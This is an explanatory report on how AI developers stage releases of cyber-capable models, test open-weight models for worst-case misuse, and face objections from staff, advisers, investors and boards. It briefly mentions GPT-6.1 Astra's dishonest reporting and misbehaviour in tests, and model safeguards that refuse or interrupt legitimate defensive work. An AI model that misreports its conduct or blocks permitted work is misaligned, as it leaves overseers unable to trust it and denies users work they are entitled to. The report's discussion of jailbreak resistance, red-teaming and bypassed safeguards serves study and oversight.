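The first users belonged to a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. They are the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and also Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. For usage beyond the credits, participants paid $25 per million tokens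 (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote.

By 2 June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that they included power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic made wide release conditional on "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber abilities.

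A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a different product, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. It offered abilities at the level of Mythos, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted partners received the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept this division since, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both from November, are the same underlying model.

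In an October post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes the post as part of Amodei's defence of Anthropic's safety record.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this claim. Two of the four months fell before Anthropic had announced the model, so only the company knows how ready the model was in February. The length of the lead is Amodei's own estimate, and he had investors as well as critics to persuade, because Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October. The claim is still plausible, since Anthropic spent those months selling its best model to a few dozen customers while its rivals worked on theirs.

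### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI and Google opened their models to the public much sooner and restricted mainly the cyber functions.

| Model | First users | What the public got | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, from 7 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with safeguards in risky areas | 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, from 3 September | The same model, refusing advanced cyber work | Promised for the "coming days" |
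| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, from 30 September | The same model with cyber guardrails, for developers and paying subscribers | 13 October |

In August, OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened the safeguards that the model's Critical cyber rating required. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the launch order was Daybreak organisations first, then paying ChatGPT customers and developers who use the API.

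For cyber work, Astra has three levels of access. Only a small group of "alpha testers" can use its full abilities, while Daybreak customers get a version that does common defensive tasks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to the advanced functions later, through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else has a model that refuses such requests, and it refuses more of them if OpenAI's systems rate the account as higher risk.

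Google began limiting releases to selected users with smaller models. In July, it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, which Google DeepMind (2026) said was meant to give defenders a head start. In September, it launched the Fairwind Program for a selected group of government agencies, cybersecurity partners and cloud customers, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

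Google gave some of these partners, and its own teams, access to Argon without its cyber guardrails. Google said it could release abilities at this level safely only in phases, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails using feedback from early testers. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) adds that teams inside and outside the company had attacked the safeguards to find weaknesses, and that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models.

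*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) offered the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers thirteen days after the announcement. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* points out that consumers using the app needed one of the two paid plans, the cheaper of which costs $20 a month in the US. Price can therefore limit access after the safety restriction has ended.

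### How developers vet users and limit everyone else

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out its conditions in unusual detail. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. An accepted organisation may give access only to its own security, incident-response or penetration-testing staff (people who attack a system with permission to find its weak points). It must authenticate each user, protect logins against phishing and keep track of who uses the model. Partners may simulate attacks or take malware apart for defence and academic research, but they may not share or resell their access, since that could let in people Google hasn't vetted.

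Anthropic now has two application routes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. By default, it stores the data of Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse. A developer can learn who a customer is through vetting, but even a trustworthy customer can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, so the developer still has to monitor how people use the model.

At all three companies, the public and restricted versions use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Ordinary users therefore lose little performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But the public version still has the dangerous abilities, and anyone who gets past the safeguards can use them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that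 used known tricks to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the rest. A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards led to the government order that took the model offline in June.

Safeguards also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt long tasks with no obvious link to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. Defenders outside the restricted programmes are affected most, because testing a system for weaknesses looks much like attacking it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber,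 a more permissive version for vetted defenders.

Early users help the developer find out where the safeguards block too much or too little, and what the model can do against real software. None of the three companies has published a numerical threshold for widening access, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on the safeguards. Each widens access when it judges its own safeguards good enough. Governments can also influence this decision. Anthropic consulted the US government before it expanded Glasswing in June, and after the export order it needed official approval to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations.

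### Why an open-weight model needs different tests

A developer can't vet the users of a model that anyone can download, so it has to rely on tests before release. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in June 2025 because of an unexpected research result that Altman thought was worth the wait. It delayed the model again in July, when Altman said he wanted more safety tests because weights "can't be pulled back" once released. He didn't name the tests.

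The papers that OpenAI published with the model in August describe how its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, since anyone could retrain it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025), for biology they used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises that required breaking into a system to find hidden text.

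The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of the training data.

This test is more demanding than a hosted model normally needs, because it has to cover what a skilled attacker could do with the weights for as long as copies exist. Like OpenAI's other capability tests, it gives only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone with better training methods may get stronger performance from the same weights.

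### What the head start is worth

The case for restricting a powerful model is that if defenders get it some months before attackers do, they can repair the flaws it finds. thezvi argues that giving Mythos to anyone with a credit card would have handed attackers unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. The best evidence that defenders used the time well is that the Glasswing partners found 10,000 flaws in about eight weeks.

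That figure counts flaws found, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Similarly, Google said that Argon found a critical weakness in software that hospitals use worldwide, but not whether anyone has fixed it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for its cyber tests (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there). Anthropic also didn't compare Mythos with the conventional tools that already scan code for errors. Without this information, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from early access to Mythos in particular.

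Access is also unequal. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but a small hospital or a town's water company will never qualify by that measure. Such organisations benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs widely used software, but they get no help with software that only they run.

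The developer decides who benefits, and its choices can suit its business. Several of the first Glasswing partners supply Anthropic with computing power or resell its models. Applicants to Fairwind have to go through a Google Cloud account team, so a defender who uses another company's cloud must first become a Google Cloud customer. In his October post, Amodei also counted turning away firms under Chinese control as one of Anthropic's safety decisions. Many people in Washington would agree with him, but it is a foreign-policy judgement made by a private company.

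OpenAI has leaned towards admitting more people. Dataconomy (2026) contrasts OpenAI's cyber programme with Anthropic's limit of around 50 organisations, and lists "democratizing access" to defensive tools among the OpenAI programme's aims. Admitting more users helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

Some critics suspect that companies limit access partly to make their models seem impressive. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's displays of restraint work as publicity while its profitable products arrive on schedule. thezvi finds this hard to believe of Mythos, since large technology and security companies were using the model and an empty claim would soon have backfired. Their cooperation suggests that the model's abilities were real, but a company can also gain publicity from a real danger. OpenAI has a clear commercial interest, since it sees defensive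 cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

R&D World suggests another motive, a shortage of computing power. Anthropic had just stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with certain outside tools, and its chatbot had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days. Anthropic might therefore have struggled to serve Mythos to everyone even if the model had been harmless. The company's stated reason was security, and the shortage is an outside inference. The two explanations are compatible, and a company gives up less by restricting a model for safety when it couldn't have met the demand anyway.

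Rivals limit how long a head start lasts. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym in early September, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Mythos Preview had scored 83% five months earlier. Each company reported its own result, so the small difference means little, but Google had clearly caught up. Anthropic's ordinary models also caught up. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off.

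Anthropic lost its lead, but these abilities did not become available to everyone, because Google restricted its model too. Defenders keep their head start only until a company publishes the weights of a comparable model or sells one without safeguards. The groups with access also keep growing. In October Google said it would open Fairwind to hundreds of new partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*, and Google has to trust the staff and passwords of each one.

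## Objections from staff and advisers: ChatGPT's shelved adult mode

OpenAI's safety thresholds did not apply to adult mode, so resistance came from employees, outside advisers and investors. OpenAI announced the feature in October 2025, kept working on it through months of objections, and shelved it in March 2026.

### From announcement to indefinite hold

OpenAI had been considering sexual content since at least May 2024, when it published a document on how its models should behave. In it, the company said it was exploring whether to allow erotica, extreme gore and profanity "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said that OpenAI wanted to give people as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, according to Michigan Public (2024). She ruled out deepfakes and said the company was not trying to create AI pornography.

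On 14 October 2025, Altman went further and announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, aiming for a December launch. OpenAI had until then kept the chatbot strict because it worried about unhealthy attachment. With parental controls and automatic age detection on the way, Altman now thought OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

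Critics included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the R rating for films, according to Fortune (2025). He added that the company would still forbid content that harms others and respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman also surprised his employees by making the announcement without warning them. The announcement caused particular frustration because OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI only hours earlier. According to the Journal, Altman also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

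OpenAI soon pushed back the December date. According to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" in an internal memo that month and told teams to concentrate on the core ChatGPT experience until the first quarter of 2026. An OpenAI executive then gave the first quarter as the new target for adult mode.

In January, OpenAI briefed the well-being council on its plans, which the members unanimously opposed. They warned that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age check. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

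Employees had also raised other risks, including compulsive use, a drift towards increasingly extreme content, and the loss of real friendships and relationships. The planned feature would offer only text, without erotic images, voice or video, and an OpenAI spokesperson described it as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

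OpenAI postponed the launch again in early March, this time without setting a new date. In a statement quoted by Tom's Guide in *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", such as intelligence and personalisation. The spokesperson said it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

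Less than three weeks later, on 25 March, the Financial Times reported that adult mode was on hold indefinitely, which OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper. When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Financial Times' sources also described internal discussions about scrapping the project, so the hold may have been a compromise between people who wanted to end it and people who still hoped to launch it.

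OpenAI had still set no launch date for adult mode in September, and ChatGPT's usual limits on erotic content remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company's main release in this area since the hold has been ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version for people aged 13 to 17, which it launched in August. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically. This requires OpenAI to identify young users, which was also one of the main problems with adult mode.

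### How many minors could have passed as adults

OpenAI estimates a user's age from the way that person uses ChatGPT. The system has run since 20 January 2026. According to the Journal, it at one point took about 12% of minors for adults, and about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the system checked all of them and made this error at the same rate throughout, the number who passed as adults would be:

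100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

This is the number of minors the system would misjudge. Fewer would go on to have sexual conversations with the chatbot. The figure rests on the assumptions that the 12% holds for all young users, that every one of them depends on the prediction, and that no other check backs it up. The next table relaxes these assumptions. The shares in its last two rows are made up to show how much the assumptions matter.

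| Assumptions | Minors wrongly treated as adults |
|---|---|
| The system checks all 100 million and misses 12% | 12 million |
| The system checks all 100 million and misses 10% | 10 million |
| Half gave their true age when they signed up; the system misses 12% of the rest | 6 million |
| As in the row above, and one in ten of those it misses tries to use adult mode | 600,000 |

The third row reflects how ChatGPT for Teens works. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 at sign-up go straight into the teen version, so the prediction matters mainly for those who lied. These users may be harder to identify than the average minor, because someone who wants to pass as an adult may behave like one, in which case the error rate among them would be above 12%. Teenagers who borrow a parent's account would add to the total.

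A stricter identity check would do the most to reduce the number of minors who could get access. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can already prove their age through Persona, an outside service that asks for a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country, according to SMARTmania's *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé*. Business Today reports that adult mode would probably also have required users to verify that they were over 18. If OpenAI had asked everyone who wanted the feature for a document, errors in the age prediction would have mattered much less. If it had asked only users whom the system suspected of being minors, the 12% of minors misjudged as adults would not have had to prove their age.

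OpenAI could also have its age prediction treat more users of uncertain age as minors. This would catch more teenagers but restrict more adults, some of whom already complain that ChatGPT treats them like children. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version have a reason to complain and a way to get out, but teenagers who pass as adults have no reason to report the mistake. OpenAI therefore hears mostly about misclassified adults, and if it responded only to complaints, it would gradually make the system more lenient.

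The error rate is uncertain. The Journal reported a rate of 12% for minors "at times", a qualification that The Decoder dropped in its later summary. The Financial Times gave an error rate of more than 10%. The Next Web took this to mean that the system could misclassify roughly one in ten users of any age, which is a different measure from the Journal's. OpenAI said the system's performance was standard for the industry and told the Journal that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. On the simplest assumptions, even a 1% error rate would let a million minors pass as adults.

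When ChatGPT for Teens appeared, outsiders could not check whether the system had improved. OpenAI had published no figures on how often the system mistook minors for adults or adults for minors, according to experts quoted in 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, wanted proof that the promised protections worked. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Torney's organisation gave the teen version that label in October after finding failures in five key areas.

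Shelving adult mode did not correct the errors in age prediction. A minor the system mistakes for an adult still gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT, without the teen protections, though the hold limits what that minor can find there.

### Why OpenAI shelved it

At least seven explanations are in circulation, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
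| Too little is known about sexual chats and emotional attachment | OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times | On the record |
| Core products matter more | OpenAI's statements in March | On the record |
| The model was hard to train safely | Two people who spoke to the Financial Times | Unnamed sources |
| Minors could get past the age check | Error rates in the press; OpenAI defended the system without denying them | Unnamed sources, with a reply on the record |
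| Employees objected | Press reports and a former senior employee | Unnamed sources |
| Investors saw too much risk for too little gain | Two people who spoke to the Financial Times | Unnamed sources |
| The scandal over Grok's images frightened OpenAI or its investors | Press accounts that connect the two | Mostly inference |

OpenAI's stated concern about attachment closely matches the warning its advisers gave in January. The company was determined to proceed then, but by late March it said there was not enough "empirical evidence" on the subject. It may have come to agree with its advisers, or it may have cited the need for research because that sounded more respectable than other reasons, such as unhappy investors. The advisers' objection alone did not stop the project, since OpenAI continued for two more months after hearing it.

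The concern has some basis. In *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, Landymore cites an internal OpenAI figure from October 2025 of half a million users a week whose conversations showed signs of psychosis. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill, or that erotica would make matters worse. But it indicates how many vulnerable people a change to the chatbot can reach, and it would have made any promise that erotic chats were safe hard to defend without research.

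Because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data that contained such content, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. These technical problems explain the delays better than they explain the indefinite hold, since OpenAI could have kept working on the filters and named a later date. The Decoder reports that OpenAI partly attributed the March delay to technical challenges and internal concerns. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) concluded from the spokesperson's statement alone that the team was not running into roadblocks.

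Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Smaller and less closely watched companies already sell AI-generated erotica, while OpenAI was courting business customers who might not want to be associated with such material. The company was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing later in the year. According to the Financial Times, investors were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants. The Next Web inferred that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but press accounts describe investors as doubtful and don't report that any of them threatened to withhold money.

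Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also worried investors because it had generated sexual images of real people, including children. Adult mode would have produced only text, so it could not have caused the same scandal. If Grok influenced the decision, it probably did so by making investors and regulators more nervous about any sexual use of AI.

OpenAI's own statements and its other decisions that week support the explanation that it shelved adult mode to focus on core products. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* notes that the company gave the same reason for closing Sora, and Engadget reports that it wanted to drop such "side quests" and concentrate on tools like coding assistants. The timing also fits, because the advisers' objection, the staff's worries and the reported flaws in the age check were all known before the early-March statement, in which OpenAI still expected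 to launch. The most visible change between that statement and the hold was the company's retreat from consumer experiments. But companies can spend months on a decision before making it public, and executives may have already lost faith in adult mode and used the retreat as a convenient moment to end it. The available evidence does not show which reason was decisive.

### What staff and advisers can do

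Advisers have the weakest position of those who objected. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council's members advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Members include researchers in psychology, children's development and human-computer interaction. Press reports counted eight members during the dispute, and OpenAI's page listed six by June 2026.

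The council has some influence over product details. When OpenAI introduced parental controls, individual members helped it decide which ones to build first and how to word the alerts that parents receive if a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI had already decided to build those controls and wanted help doing it well. On adult mode, the members told the company not to launch at all, and it had no obligation to agree. Their opposition mattered more once the Journal reported it, because investors, journalists and lawyers could then see that OpenAI's own experts had warned it.

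Employees can object earlier and with better information. A formal review gives them the most power because it turns a worry into a test result that somebody has to answer. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, could point to its misbehavior in tests. But the opponents of adult mode had to predict how millions of people would behave over months or years, which nobody could test before launch.

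A safety concern can stall inside a company when the evidence for it isn't strong. In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied people who used ChatGPT heavily and found troubling effects. According to an account republished by MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea from the study to prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The colleagues' criticism may have been fair, but a break reminder is inexpensive and easy to reverse, so it shouldn't require as much proof as a drug.

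An employee can also tell managers directly that a product should not launch. Ryan Beiermeister did so as vice-president of OpenAI's product policy team, which writes the rules for using the company's products. She told colleagues that she opposed adult mode, and that she thought OpenAI did too little to block child-exploitation content and keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague on grounds of sex, an allegation she calls "absolutely false", and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Her firing may still have made other employees more reluctant to speak up, because they could not check why a prominent critic of the feature had lost her job.

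A former senior employee told the Financial Times that adult mode had contributed to his decision to leave OpenAI. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family", he said. He is apparently not Beiermeister, since Engadget refers to a man. Tom's Guide mentions another senior executive who reportedly left in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. When someone resigns over a decision, the company loses expertise and may get bad publicity, but it also has one fewer opponent of the decision on its staff. Employees have more power when they threaten to leave together, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 to bring Altman back after the board dismissed him.

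### Public letters and the cost of speaking out

Agreements that employees have signed can deter them from warning the public. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, so refusing could cost them more than several years' salary. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

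The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, including all four who were still employed there. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish people for it financially.
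- Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against staff who make risk-related confidential information public after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of AI's risks were not yet regulated. Adult mode is a good example of this gap, since an employee who thought erotic chats would harm lonely users had no illegal activity to report.

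The letter asked for a right to speak but left launch decisions to executives. Even if OpenAI had accepted every principle, opponents of adult mode could have objected more safely but still couldn't have stopped it. Confidentiality also still limits what critics can usefully say. If a former employee calls a launch reckless, the public can't judge the claim without the test results.

Employees who stay also risk losing equity. If their shares will be worth much more after a successful listing, they have a financial reason to want popular products and few scandals. These aims can conflict, but for many employees they probably didn't in the case of adult mode, because the feature was likely to bring in little revenue and cause a good deal of embarrassment. Staff who object to a highly profitable model may get less support from colleagues.

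### Whether recruits spread safety practices

AI researchers can also influence companies they never join, Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). When a company adopts a responsible practice, people who care about it choose to work there. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic for this reason to tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

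The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that loses several of them for the same reason has a strong motive to fix the problem. It should work best for practices that candidates can see from outside and rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a safety policy or dropping a harsh exit agreement. It should work less well for expensive decisions like delaying a flagship model, since a company might prefer to lose a few recruits. Some candidates will also choose the employer with the highest pay or the fewest restrictions, which pushes companies in the opposite direction. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

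Amodei's evidence is thin. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of a responsible practice, but he doesn't say how many, name the practices or identify a company that changed. He knows what his recruits tell him, but he can see much less of what happens inside a rival afterwards. A company that becomes "interested" in a practice may also adopt only its name. Amodei also has a stake in the conclusion, because it supports his claim that the industry is safer with Anthropic in it.

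The spread of outside evaluators illustrates the difficulty. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. Recruits may have had nothing to do with this apparent race to the top. Between September and November, OpenAI and other leading companies signed a White House accord that called for independent external auditors, and OpenAI was still dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. A better test would be to ask recruiters at several companies what candidates had told them, then check whether the practices candidates mentioned spread faster than others that were equally easy to adopt.

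Recruitment can also make the companies that lose people less cautious, because if the researchers who worry most about safety gather at one developer, its rivals have fewer employees who will object to a risky launch. By the time OpenAI shelved adult mode, at least one of its senior critics had chosen to leave and another had been fired.

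## Investors, boards and ownership

People who own or finance an AI company have formal power over its decisions only if its charter or a contract lets them appoint directors, vote or refuse consent. Otherwise they have only influence, which depends on how much the company still needs from them. The investors who doubted ChatGPT's adult mode, for example, had no vote on it, and OpenAI closed Sora even though Disney had planned to take a stake in the company.

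### How money reaches a release decision

Investors have the most influence before they pay, when they can still walk away over a launch rather than just complain about it. A company about to raise money or list its shares therefore has more reason to avoid a scandal, and also more reason to have an impressive new model to show. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that this gave the company flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Bloomberg reported that by November OpenAI was raising more money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

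Contracts for computing power create a steadier pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI bill was to reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was in place, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At that rate, six weeks would cost:

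$3.1 billion × 12 ÷ 52 × 6 ≈ $4.3 billion

A six-week delay to one model wouldn't waste the whole sum, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or do other research. But it would owe the money whether or not it released a new model. Customers mostly pay by usage, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash, as Anthropic warned in a passage summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

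More than 80% of Anthropic's sales in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In 2025, nearly a quarter of its revenue came from just two customers, neither tied to a long contract (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)). If either switched to a rival because a model was late, the loss would show up in Anthropic's next accounts.

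thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, before it had sold any shares to the public. It could afford a delay of several weeks, whereas a developer with only enough money for a few months might have to launch or close.

Partners can influence a company without votes. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic that generally carry no vote, but they supply its computing power and resell its models. Either could make a launch harder by giving its own models priority on its cloud, a risk that Anthropic also listed.

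### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper, few boards in the technology industry had as much freedom to act. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its directors had no duty to the subsidiary's investors. The subsidiary had advised investors in its terms to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board and heard of the decision only shortly before the public did.

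Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and to any employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Besides loyalty to Altman, employees had a financial reason to sign, because a planned sale of their shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead without him. On 21 November the company announced an agreement for his return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

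OpenAI's directors reversed their dismissal of Sam Altman because the staff could leave for jobs at Microsoft, which would have left the board in control of a company with few employees. They did so without being overruled by a court or outvoted by investors. The board had also told employees almost nothing about its reasons, so it was asking them to risk their jobs and savings for a decision they couldn't judge.

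The episode is a weaker test of safety oversight than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, however, said that Altman had several times misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the board was not trying to stop a particular model. A board that blocked one launch might keep its staff's support if it could show them the failed tests.

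Part of the mistrust concerned the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the panel's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, but the newspaper later reported that the company had confirmed it. The journalist Keach Hagey has described a second dispute, in which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

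If these accounts are right, the panel's members could not always use their veto, because nobody had asked them. The India test was small, and people at a company could disagree in good faith about whether a limited trial counts as deployment. But the public often first uses a new model in trials like this, so the rule needed to be clear about whether it covered them.

### OpenAI since the 2025 recapitalisation

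OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Later funding rounds will have diluted these stakes.

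The Foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control comes from special rights to appoint and remove directors. Microsoft has a slightly larger stake but no such rights. Its strength came from its contracts. The October 2025 agreement let it use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of its cloud services.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the reorganisation because they supervise charities. They let it proceed in return for commitments, several of which concern releases:

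- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays a committee of the Foundation and oversees how the company develops and deploys models.
- The SSC may require extra safeguards, and may halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own thresholds.
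- The chair of the SSC sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.

The SSC can halt a release, while the Preparedness Framework lets the Safety Advisory Group only advise. The SSC can also act on faults for which the framework has no threshold, such as the dishonest reporting that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. Its power is narrower than the one the board used in 2023. The committee can stop one model without dismissing anybody, so employees have less reason to revolt.

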